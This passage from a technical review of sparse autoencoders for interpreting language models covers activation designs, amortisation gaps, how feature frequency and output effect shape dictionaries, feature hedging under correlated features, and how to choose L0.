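The penalty μ is the same for weak and strong activations. If directions are perpendicular, a latent of strength a lowers the squared error by a², so activating it lowers the total loss when a² is greater than μ. The best threshold is therefore the square root of μ, which is 0.8 for μ = 0.64. In the example, the third latent stays on because it lowers the error by 0.81, while the fourth stays off because it would lower the error by only 0.09.

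For a single hidden state, moving the threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so its gradient is zero. The average loss over many hidden states does change, because some readings always lie close to the threshold. Training estimates this effect from the readings inside a narrow window of width ε around θᵢ. Each of them contributes

(2θᵢ(r · dᵢ) − μ) / ε

to the gradient of the threshold, and readings outside the window contribute nothing. Take μ = 0.64, a threshold of 0.8 and a window from 0.75 to 0.85. A reading of 0.78 leaves the latent off, so the residual contains 0.78 of its direction and the contribution is about +6.1, which lowers the threshold. A reading of 0.82 turns the latent on and leaves no residual along it. The contribution is −6.4, which raises the threshold. The two nearly cancel, as they should at the best threshold.

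This substitute for a missing gradient is called a straight-through estimator. A very narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few readings fall inside it, while a wide one makes it inaccurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a width of 0.001 after scaling the hidden states. The count penalty affects only the thresholds, so only the reconstruction error trains the encoder and decoder.

"Jumping Ahead" compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders, each with 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens, on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal L0, JumpReLU affected the model's predictions less than Gated did, and as little as TopK or slightly less. Human raters found all three similarly interpretable. The paper calls JumpReLU a mild improvement.

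JumpReLU and TopK both produced more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated did. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or at most about 79 latents, but 79 of them would account for about eight of the latents active on an average token. An L1 penalty discourages frequent strong activations because it grows with their size, while a count penalty adds the same amount for each active latent. This may explain part of the difference.

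Because μ fixes L0 only indirectly, reaching a chosen L0 can take several training runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried penalizing the squared relative distance from a target L0. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its JumpReLU autoencoders to target L0 values of 80 and 160.

### Which designs lead

The 2024 papers do not give a single ranking of these methods. Gao and colleagues found TopK the best overall, but at one width it only equalled Gated. Shi and colleagues point out that comparisons of Gated and TopK differ in how they match widths, measure accuracy and deal with dead latents. Which of BatchTopK and JumpReLU does better depends on the measure. In Bussmann and colleagues' tests, BatchTopK did better on GPT-2 at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B it had less reconstruction error at every level, but JumpReLU preserved the model's predictions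 better except at the lowest L0.

*SAEBench* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on language models on eight measures. For an L0 below 100, its ranking by reconstruction, from best to worst, is BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal (which changes its penalty during training) and plain ReLU. Matryoshka autoencoders, which also train smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, reconstructed less accurately than several other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values.

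*SynthSAEBench* (2026) found much the same on artificial data, where the true features are known. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were about equal in both reconstruction and the quality of their latents. Matryoshka recovered the features best despite its poor explained variance, which makes it another case of better latents with higher reconstruction error. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are therefore the strongest general choices for reconstruction in these tests, and plain L1 is the weakest.

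### One pass through a linear encoder

All of these designs apply one linear map to the hidden state and then select which of the resulting values to keep, instead of running a step-by-step search on every example as classical sparse coding does. Statisticians call this amortised inference because the computation used for training is spread over every later use. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code every time.

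O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a linear map followed by a ReLU can't do this when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active together. Three directions in a plane are enough to see why:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.6, 0.8)
- c = (−0.6, −0.8)

If at most two of the features a, b and c are present at once, with positive strengths, every hidden state has exactly one correct code. The encoder direction for a must give 1 for a alone. It must also give 1 for a + b and for a + c, so its dot products with b and c must both be 0. The only vector in the plane perpendicular to both b and c is (0, 0), which gives 0 for a instead of 1. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the output has to be right at every strength.

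Changing the activation function does not remove this obstacle. TopK and JumpReLU might select the right latents, but the activations they keep are still linear functions of the hidden state. However, the theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out recovering every possible code exactly, but an encoder may still be nearly right on most hidden states that occur in practice.

O'Neill and colleagues estimated the gap's size on data generated from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the codes from step-by-step sparse coding correlated over 10% better with the true codes than those from a standard autoencoder. The team also trained three systems with 16,896 latents each on a layer of GPT-2 small. Replacing the linear encoder with a one-hidden-layer MLP lowered the normalized error from 0.061 to 0.055 and L0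 from 36 to 31, but doubled the number of dead latents. An iterative method, which the team had not optimized for this scale, had a higher error of 0.070 and an effective L0 of about 19.

The MLP's latents were also easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each latent from its strongest examples, and a second copy used that description to predict where the latent would fire. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for the MLP encoder and about 0.6 for the other two systems. O'Neill and colleagues say this advantage still needs an explanation, and they did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

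Some researchers prefer weak encoders because the layers of a language model also read hidden states through linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so the model itself might not be able to use a property that only a long search can recover. O'Neill and colleagues reply that hidden states come from many rounds of attention and MLP computation, so there is little reason to restrict the encoder to one linear step. A latent can be easy to describe without affecting the model's output, so a good description score does not settle the question. Shi and colleagues report that the argument for weak encoders was not tested empirically.

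### Matching pursuit

A middle course is to build a few steps of the search into the encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, do this with matching pursuit, an algorithm from 1993. It starts with the hidden state minus the bias as the residual, and then repeats two steps:

1. Find the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Add that dot product to the latent's activation, and subtract the corresponding arrow from the residual.

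With the three directions above, 2a + b = (1.4, 0.8), and its dot products with a, b and c are 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48. An encoder that used the decoder directions in a single pass would miss b. Matching pursuit first sets a to 1.4, which leaves (0, 0.8). The dot product with b is now 0.64, so b fires. Later steps return to a and b and bring their activations ever closer to 2 and 1.

Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on the earlier choices, so the encoder can find features that no single linear map can. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, but not always to earlier ones. In the example, subtracting b brings back 0.384 of a.

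Costa and colleagues tested the design on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. In the low-overlap setting, ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders drew the child directions towards their parents. Matryoshka kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from one another. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of relation as long as the siblings overlapped only moderately, but it too became inaccurate at high overlap.

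Matching pursuit explained more variance at the same L0 on four vision models. On the image-and-text model CLIP, standard autoencoders mostly learned separate latents for pictures and captions, while matching pursuit learned many that responded to both.

Users can also change the number of steps after training. Each added step lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, whereas a TopK autoencoder's reconstructions can get worse when k differs from its training value. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ReLU autoencoders stop improving because they can't activate more latents than they learned to activate in training.

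In its plain form, matching pursuit compares the residual with the whole dictionary at each step, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much encoder computation as one pass. The search is also greedy and may start with a poor choice. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the state (1, 1) is the sum of the first two. Matching pursuit first chooses the third, because its dot product of 1.4 is the largest, and some error remains after two steps. Costa and colleagues do not present the design as generally superior, and their main results on real models come from vision rather than language.

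### The geometry each encoder assumes

An encoder can isolate a concept only if the region where a latent fires has a shape that suits the concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that ReLU and JumpReLU assume concepts are linearly separable, whereas TopK assumes they differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions.

A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, where the dot product of its encoder direction and the input, plus a constant, is positive. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. This makes it hard for a latent to pick out a concept with direction (0.6, 0.8) when other concepts have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) on either side. Suppose the encoder direction is also (0.6, 0.8). At strength 1, the middle concept has a dot product of 1 with it, while (1, 0) has 0.6 and (0, 1) has 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 isolates the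 middle concept. But at strength 2, (1, 0) has a dot product of 1.2 and also activates the latent.

TopK with k = 1 and no encoder constants gets all of these cases right. Doubling the hidden state doubles every reading but leaves their order unchanged, so the choice of latent depends only on the hidden state's direction. For the same reason, this TopK can't give separate latents to two concepts that lie along the same direction at strengths 1 and 3. A ReLU latent with a suitable constant can fire only on the stronger one.

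TopK assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions because its k is fixed. A concept that varies within a five-dimensional space may need several latents, but TopK allows it the same number as a concept that varies along one direction and needs only one. BatchTopK relaxes this limit. After training, it uses a fixed threshold, so its boundaries are flat, like those of JumpReLU.

All of these encoders feed the same kind of decoder, which adds up directions with non-negative multipliers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with dictionaries that treat concepts as points and rebuild each hidden state as a weighted average of a few of them. Such an average stays within the shape that the points enclose, while a sum of directions can extend without limit, so a sparse autoencoder's decoder represents a stronger instance of a concept as a longer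 vector.

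## How often and how strongly a direction must fire

A dictionary with fewer latents than the model has features must leave some features out. Training minimizes the average loss over many tokens, so it favors the latents that reduce that loss most. For features that occur independently and have perpendicular directions, a simple formula ranks them by how much a latent for each would reduce the loss.

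### Ranking candidate directions

With an L1 penalty, a latent for a direction of strength a lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² on each token where the direction is present, as the single-latent calculation showed. On other tokens it changes nothing. If the direction is present on a share p of tokens, the latent's worth is

worth = p × (a − λ/2)²

With λ = 0.4, three candidates compare as follows:

| Strength | Share of tokens | Worth |
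|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.0001 × 4.8² = 0.0023 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.0001 × 9.8² = 0.0096 |

If a dictionary has room for only two of these directions, keeping the first and third gives the lowest loss. A direction that fires on 0.01% of tokens would need a strength of 8.2 to reduce the loss as much as the first does. In general, a direction that fires 100 times less often has to exceed the threshold λ/2 by ten times as much to give the same reduction.

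If a direction's strength varies, its strongest occurrences contribute most of its value. A direction with strength 1 on half of its tokens and 9 on the other half averages 5, but at a frequency of 0.01% it is worth 0.0039, compared with 0.0023 for a direction with a constant strength of 5.

Designs without shrinkage give a similar ranking. A latent that keeps its full activation and has no penalty is worth p × a², so the first and third candidates are both worth 0.01.

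The formula doesn't account for what a feature means. Suppose a feature marks instructions for making a nerve agent and occurs on one token in ten million. For its latent to reduce the loss as much as one for a common word ending that occurs with strength 1 on 1% of tokens, the feature would need a strength of about 253. At any lower strength, a latent for the word ending would reduce the loss more, though a safety researcher might care far more about the nerve agent. The researcher could raise the feature's frequency by training the dictionary on more text about chemical weapons.

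### Where the formula stops holding

The formula assumes that a direction without its own latent stays entirely unexplained, but an overlapping latent can explain part of it. For example, if the dictionary already has a latent whose direction has a dot product of 0.6 with the direction of strength 5, that latent can fire at 2.8 and lower the loss by 7.84. A dedicated latent would then lower the loss by only a further 15.2 instead of 23.04, so its worth would fall from 0.0023 to 0.0015.

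The constant b similarly lowers the worth of very frequent directions, because it can supply their average. For a direction with strength 1 on half of all tokens, the formula gives a worth of 0.32, but the true worth is 0.09.

Encoders also make mistakes, which matter most for rare directions. Suppose interference makes the strength-5 latent fire at 0.3 on 1% of tokens, none of which contain its direction. Each false activation adds 0.09 to the error and 0.12 to the penalty. Averaged over all tokens, this adds 0.0021 to the loss, which cancels nearly all of the latent's benefit.

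Even when the formula holds, training may not find the best dictionary it describes. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a direction that fires on 0.01% of tokens appears about 0.4 times on average, so most updates include no example of it. Features that tend to occur together also change the ranking, because one latent can represent several of them.

### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested how a concept's frequency affects whether it has a latent. They used 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater judged whether any of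 the descriptions was specific to the concept. To estimate frequencies, the team counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

Common concepts were more likely than rare ones to have a latent. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents out of 34 million, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. If the pattern continues, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

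This fits the ranking formula if the concepts have similar strengths, which the study did not measure. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the threshold reflects Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. If so, doubling the number of live latents would halve the threshold, provided the dictionary keeps the most frequent features.

The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so a rare concept might lack a latent because the dictionary had few examples to learn from, or because Sonnet had learned the concept less well. Lack of knowledge can't explain every gap, because Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in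 New York state" would together identify New York City.

### Recovering known features

Artificial data lets researchers check every feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used vectors of 100 numbers generated from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features present at a time. Most feature strengths were close to 1, so the formula would rank the features almost entirely by frequency. In the more realistic version of the data, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 samples to 1 in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, which matched the data.

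All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Missing the rest barely affects explained variance because those features occur so rarely. Under this distribution, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. A dictionary could miss the remaining 57% of features and still lose little more than 1% of the variance.

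However, these dictionaries had enough latents for every feature, so a shortage of latents cannot explain the failure. A second version of the test gave all features the same frequency, and therefore nearly the same worth. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding only 3 of the 3,200.

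Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves less room for alternative ways to reconstruct the data. BatchTopK can fit a dictionary that uses 5 latents on one sample and 35 on another, whereas TopK must use 20 on every sample. Using 20 suits this data because most samples contained between 11 and 29 features. The features were also equally frequent, so TopK had plenty of examples of each. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

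The task is also hard for a one-pass encoder. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.1, and the interference from 20 of them adds up to roughly 0.45. If the encoder used the true directions, dozens of absent features would give stronger readings than a typical present one. The true dictionary may therefore reconstruct the data little better than a wrong one.

TopK's lead may not carry over to language models. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artifact of the simplified setup because on real hidden states TopK, like the other designs, barely beat versions of itself with frozen random parts. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data, where features are correlated. TopK again came closest to the true directions and Matryoshka did worst, although Matryoshka had ranked first in the benchmark's own tests. Training settings may matter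 as much as the choice of design.

L1 autoencoders failed in a similar way in Plascencia (2026), *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The study set out to map the settings under which an autoencoder recovers known features or merges them. Its data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight present at a time on average and strengths between 1 and 2. Plascencia ran 200 fits under a protocol fixed in advance, and another 3,300 with an ordinary optimizer over a wider range of settings. No run recovered all 256 features, and none merged two of them under the study's strict definition. (A third of the 3,300 runs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered everything.)

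In the 200 protocol runs, the error was at most about a thousandth of the data's average squared length. But the codes were 10–28 times denser than the true ones, and at the best setting only 3.6% of features had a closely matching latent. Plascencia doubled the training time at one setting, which made almost no difference. In the loss above, λ was at most 0.02, so the threshold λ/2 was at most 0.01, and by the formula every feature would get a latent. The weak penalty also did little to discourage dense codes, although raising λ to the top of the range did not make them sparser.

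The study can't isolate the effect of rarity because, as it increased the share of nested features (those that occur only when a more general feature is present), it also lowered their frequency from 1 in 32 samples to 1 in 1,024. Recovery failed even when all features were independent and equally frequent, so something other than rarity must be responsible, perhaps the combination of overlapping directions and a linear encoder.

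### Size and effect on the output

Squared error treats all directions alike, but later layers of the network may amplify one direction and ignore another. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, express this as a weighted squared error. For small errors, and with a suitable choice of perpendicular directions,

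change in output ≈ ½ × (s₁e₁² + s₂e₂² + …)

Here eᵢ is the error along direction i and sᵢ is the output's sensitivity to that direction. The change in output is a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose dropping one direction leaves an error of 5 where the sensitivity is 0.01, and dropping another leaves an error of 1 where the sensitivity is 1. The squared errors are 25 and 1, but the output changes by 0.125 and 0.5. Training on squared error would keep the first direction, even though dropping the second changes the output four times as much.

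Bernas and colleagues searched seven language models for small sets of components that preserved either the hidden state or the model's predictions, using older decomposition methods instead of sparse autoencoders. Preserving the hidden state typically required 73.0% of the components, while preserving the predictions typically required only 6.6%. The smaller set left about 96% of the variance unexplained but lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. These figures come from a single penalty setting and one token per text, so the exact shares may differ elsewhere.

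The size of an error poorly predicts its effect in other tests too. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to MLP outputs in language models and found only a weak correlation between a vector's length and the change in prediction loss. A vector's effect could vary by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction in GPT-2 small that a standard autoencoder preserved for little benefit. The hidden states before layer 10 varied most along this direction, largely because of extreme values at the first token. When they replaced the component along it at later tokens with its value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading directions of variation.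 Yet the standard dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from this direction, while a dictionary trained on the model's output had two in the same region.

### End-to-end training

Braun and colleagues obtained that second dictionary by changing what the autoencoder has to preserve. Their method, end-to-end training, puts the reconstruction x̂ in place of the hidden state, runs the rest of the model and compares its predictions with the original ones:

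loss = KL(original predictions, predictions from x̂) + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The language model's parameters stay fixed. A second version of the loss adds the squared error of the hidden states at later layers, because x̂ might produce the right predictions through unusual computations in those layers. Neither version includes the squared error at the autoencoder's own layer.

Three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they damage predictions by similar amounts, show the gain:

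| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions raised the prediction loss by less than 45% as much as the standard version did, and automated interpretability scores did not differ significantly between the standard version and the one that includes later layers.

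End-to-end training weights a direction by its effect on the output rather than its size, but the loss is still an average over tokens. A feature that strongly affects the output on only one token in ten million therefore contributes very little to the loss.

Training took 2–3.5 times as long. The output-only version also reconstructed hidden states badly, and its latents varied greatly between random seeds. After the first token, its reconstructions at layer 6 were only 31% as long as the originals, compared with 92% for the standard autoencoder. Layers of GPT-2 rescale the hidden state before using it, so an autoencoder can reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking its whole code, with relatively little effect on the output. Adding the later-layer errors made the latents consistent between seeds and raised the length of the reconstructions to 56% of the originals.

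Olmo and colleagues object that end-to-end latents seem to influence the model less than standard ones do. Their alternative keeps squared error as the loss but changes how TopK chooses latents. It ranks each latent by

aᵢ × (1 + β|dᵢ · g|)

where g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the hidden state and β is a constant. A latent therefore ranks higher if a small change along its direction would affect the prediction more. On GPT-2 small, this version had about the same reconstruction error as TopK and did slightly less damage to predictions. When the team steered the model with individual latents, the tokens that each latent promotes gained over five times as much probability on average as with TopK. Most of the improvement came from having fewer latents with no effect. As defined, however, the method needs a gradient from the language model for every code.

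Training on squared error and adding the output term only at the end takes less compute. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a KL term for the last 25 million tokens and rescaled it at every batch to match the squared error. This removed 20–50% of the rise in prediction loss. On Gemma 2 2B, the method matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time, but did worse at 20. A correction with very few parameters gave more than half of the benefit, which suggests that much of the damage comes from a simple shared error rather than a poor choice of directions. However, Karvonen's end-to-end baseline kept the squared error that Braun and colleagues had removed, so the comparison does not show that a short finetune would reproduce their smaller dictionaries.

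Karvonen's finetune improved predictions but had mixed effects on the latents' usefulness. Individual latents in ReLU autoencoders became better at detecting given concepts, but removing latents became less effective at correcting a biased classifier.

Latents that affect the output may also be hard to name. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) tested two dictionaries in a physics model, both trained on reconstruction and output. In each, six latents affected the model's estimate of a particle's direction, but none matched any tested physical concept, such as energy or depth. Both dictionaries also contained a recognizable latent for bright, clean events, but removing it did not affect the estimate.

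## Correlated features and too little capacity

The formula for a latent's worth assumes that features occur independently, but in real text they rarely do. A mention of Paris makes France more likely and basketball less likely. If a dictionary has too few latents, or allows too few to fire at once, a latent can lower the squared error by pointing partly towards features that tend to occur with its own and partly away from features that tend to be absent when its own is present. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

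### One latent for two features

Suppose a dictionary has one latent and the data contain two features with perpendicular directions and strength 1. Feature 1 occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with feature 2 on another 10%. Feature 2 never occurs alone. The encoder and decoder use the same direction and have no bias terms, so the latent's activation is the dot product of the input with that direction.

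A latent that points along feature 1 reconstructs the first group of tokens perfectly and misses feature 2 on the second group. Tilting it by an angle θ towards feature 2 gives an expected error of

0.3 × sin²θ + 0.1 × (1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest where tan 2θ = 2/3, which is a tilt of about 17 degrees.

| Latent's direction | Error, feature 1 alone | Error, both features | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
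| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Tilted 17° | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| Tilted 45° | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

The impure direction gives lower error. A small tilt θ reduces the error on tokens with both features in proportion to θ and increases the error on the other tokens in proportion to θ², so some tilt always lowers the total error. Giving the pure latent a bias that supplies feature 2's average strength would lower its error only to 0.090.

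An L1 penalty makes almost no difference here. The tilt raises the average activation from 0.400 to 0.412, so with λ = 0.1 it increases the penalty by about 0.001 but reduces the error by 0.030. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for these probabilities and for a case where the two features occur together more often than feature 1 occurs alone. In both cases, the best direction was a mixture, with or without the penalty.

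### Negative correlation and the L1 penalty

Chanin and colleagues also trained one-latent autoencoders with a decoder bias, on data where feature 1 is present in 25% of samples. When feature 2 occurred independently in 20% of samples, the latent represented only feature 1, and the bias contained 0.2 of feature 2. Feature 2's average strength is 0.2 whether or not feature 1 is present, so adding some of feature 2 to the latent would not improve reconstruction.

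Now suppose feature 2 occurs in 10% of the samples that contain feature 1 and 20% of those that don't. If the latent fires only for feature 1, the best estimate of feature 2's strength is 0.1 when the latent is on and 0.2 when it is off. The bias adds 0.2 to every reconstruction, so the latent must subtract 0.1. Its direction becomes (1, −0.1) before rescaling to length 1. The trained latent did contain a negative component of feature 2.

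For an encoder that responds only to feature 1, mixing lowers the error by

q(1 − q)Δ²

where q is the share of samples with feature 1, and Δ is the difference between feature 2's average strength with feature 1 and without it. Because Δ is squared, negative correlation rewards mixing as much as positive correlation does. In this example the saving is only about 0.002, but the L1 penalty does nothing to oppose it, since a negative component in the encoder never makes the latent fire more often.

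The sparsity penalty helps keep the latent pure when the features have a weak positive correlation and feature 2 sometimes occurs alone. A latent tilted towards feature 2 also fires on samples that contain only feature 2, which increases the penalty. When feature 2 occurred in 20% of the samples with feature 1 and 10% of those without it, the latent was mixed at λ = 0.001 and pure at λ = 0.1.

With a second latent, the autoencoder recovered both features exactly, whether their correlation was positive or negative, so the shortage of latents had caused the hedging. The exception is when one feature occurs only if a more general one is present. In that case, adding a second latent replaces hedging with absorption, in which the general latent stops firing on the cases that the specific one covers.

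### Hedging in Gemma and Llama

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding latents to trained autoencoders. They made two copies of an autoencoder, added 64 latents to one, and trained both on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They took the difference between the old latents' directions in the two copies, measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and subtracted what 64 random directions would give. An average above zero indicates hedging.

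Their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b showed less hedging as width grew. In Gemma, hedging was by far the highest at 4,096 latents and below, and it had not reached zero at 65,536, the widest dictionary they trained. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than L1 autoencoders, which is consistent with the L1 penalty discouraging some positive mixing.

In one easily interpreted case, a single latent added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along this new direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears mainly in such links but has other uses.

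The size of the measure means little by itself, because it grows with the number of added latents up to about 250. The experiment also showed only a small effect of L0, but it may be a poor test of that effect, since adding latents does not raise the number that can fire on a token.

*SynthSAEBench* reports that strengthening the correlations between features in artificial data raised explained variance but made the latents slightly worse at detecting the features they matched.

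### Too few active latents

Hedging can also occur when every feature has a latent. In the first example, we can add a second latent that points at feature 2 but allow only one latent to fire per token. If latent 1 fires on the 10% of tokens with both features, because feature 1 is very slightly stronger, the reconstruction omits feature 2 and the expected error is again 0.100. Tilting latent 1 by 17 degrees again lowers the error to 0.070.

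In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this for TopK autoencoders whose encoder and decoder share their directions. If some inputs contain more than k features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there. Because the proof omits biases, it predicts only positive mixing. In their experiments, which include a bias, uncorrelated features do not mix and negatively correlated ones mix with a negative sign, which fits the earlier calculation better.

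The smallest of these experiments has five features, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 (the average number of features present per sample) is 2. One of them, the shared feature, is correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 found all five. One with an L0 of 1.8 mixed the shared feature into the latents for the other four, even when it started from the correct dictionary, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

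Their main experiment uses 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An autoencoder with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for frequent features were the most mixed. This autoencoder still had a lower squared error than the correct dictionary limited to 5 active latents (2.73 compared with 4.88).

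### The error-against-L0 curve

Sparse autoencoders are usually compared by their reconstruction error at equal L0. In this experiment, the correct dictionary does worse on that comparison at every L0 below 11. A researcher whose new training method recovered a model's true features might therefore discard it because its error curve looked worse.

The objection does not apply at the true L0, where the trained and correct dictionaries are the same. But the true L0 of a language model's hidden states is unknown, and many published comparisons, including the SAEBench ranking by reconstruction, cover L0 values below 100. If the true value is higher, a design could lead partly because it mixes features more effectively. The reconstruction curve doesn't show whether the leading designs do this. If they do, that would help explain why Matryoshka autoencoders do well on other measures despite their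 weaker reconstruction.

Matching pursuit, the step-by-step encoder, is a second example of low error with poor latents. It had the highest explained variance in *SynthSAEBench* but matched the true features badly. When *SynthSAEBench* represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit's explained variance rose further and its match to the features got worse. It seems to have used the accidental overlaps to reconstruct hidden states without finding the true features.

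Mixed latents may also make steering less predictable. Adding a mixed latent's direction pushes the model towards all of its features at once, possibly in a combination that never occurs in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with sparse autoencoders has had disappointing results, but they did not test it.

### Too many active latents

If L0 is instead above the true value, the spare activations allow several dictionaries to reconstruct the data equally well, so reconstruction error no longer identifies the correct one. For example, feature 1 alone is (1, 0), which also equals 0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6).

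The forum post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* compares the two failures on 20 features with a true L0 of about 5. Feature 0 is positively correlated with all the others. An autoencoder with 20 latents gave these results:

| L0 | Latents |
|---|---|
| 3 | Feature 0 mixed into the others more strongly; latents for the ten or so most frequent features unrecognizable |
| 4 | Feature 0 mixed into all the others, with no latent of its own |
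| 5 | All 20 features recovered |
| 6 | Some latents slightly wrong, with no consistent pattern |
| 8 | Most latents wrong, still with no consistent pattern |

Rare features suffer most when L0 is too high, and frequent ones when it is too low.

A high L0 also seems easier to correct. In the 50-feature experiment, an autoencoder whose L0 gradually fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong latents. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it therefore makes sense when the true value is unknown.

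Another remedy in the forum post is to train on the sum of two reconstruction errors, one with 4 active latents and one with 8. With equal weights, some hedging remained. With 20 times as much weight on the second error, the autoencoder recovered all the features, although training at 8 alone had failed. The post includes no test of this on a language model, where the two values would be much harder to choose.

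A reader of the post asked what the goal should be if a model has a nearly endless tail of rare features, and the author replied that this is a question about width rather than L0, since only a limited number of features should be present on any one token. But a narrower dictionary also needs a lower L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, dictionaries with 25 latents for the 50 features did best at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features are present on average, and some hedging remained even at that L0.

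### Decoder similarity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to detect a bad L0 without knowing the features. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions should overlap. The measure is

decoder similarity = average of |dᵢ · dⱼ| over all pairs of latents

If two latents have otherwise perpendicular directions and each contains 0.3 of the same extra feature, their dot product is 0.09. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b typically have a dot product of about 0.02. If the extra feature's component were negative in one of the latents, the dot product would be negative, so the measure uses absolute values.

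In the 50-feature experiment, decoder similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly 11 when the features shared 40 dimensions.

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b at a range of L0 values. Similarity rose sharply when L0 was low. It had a clear minimum in Llama, but stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 in layer 5 of Gemma. In both models, the sharp rise began just below an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect a labelled concept, peaked near the same L0.

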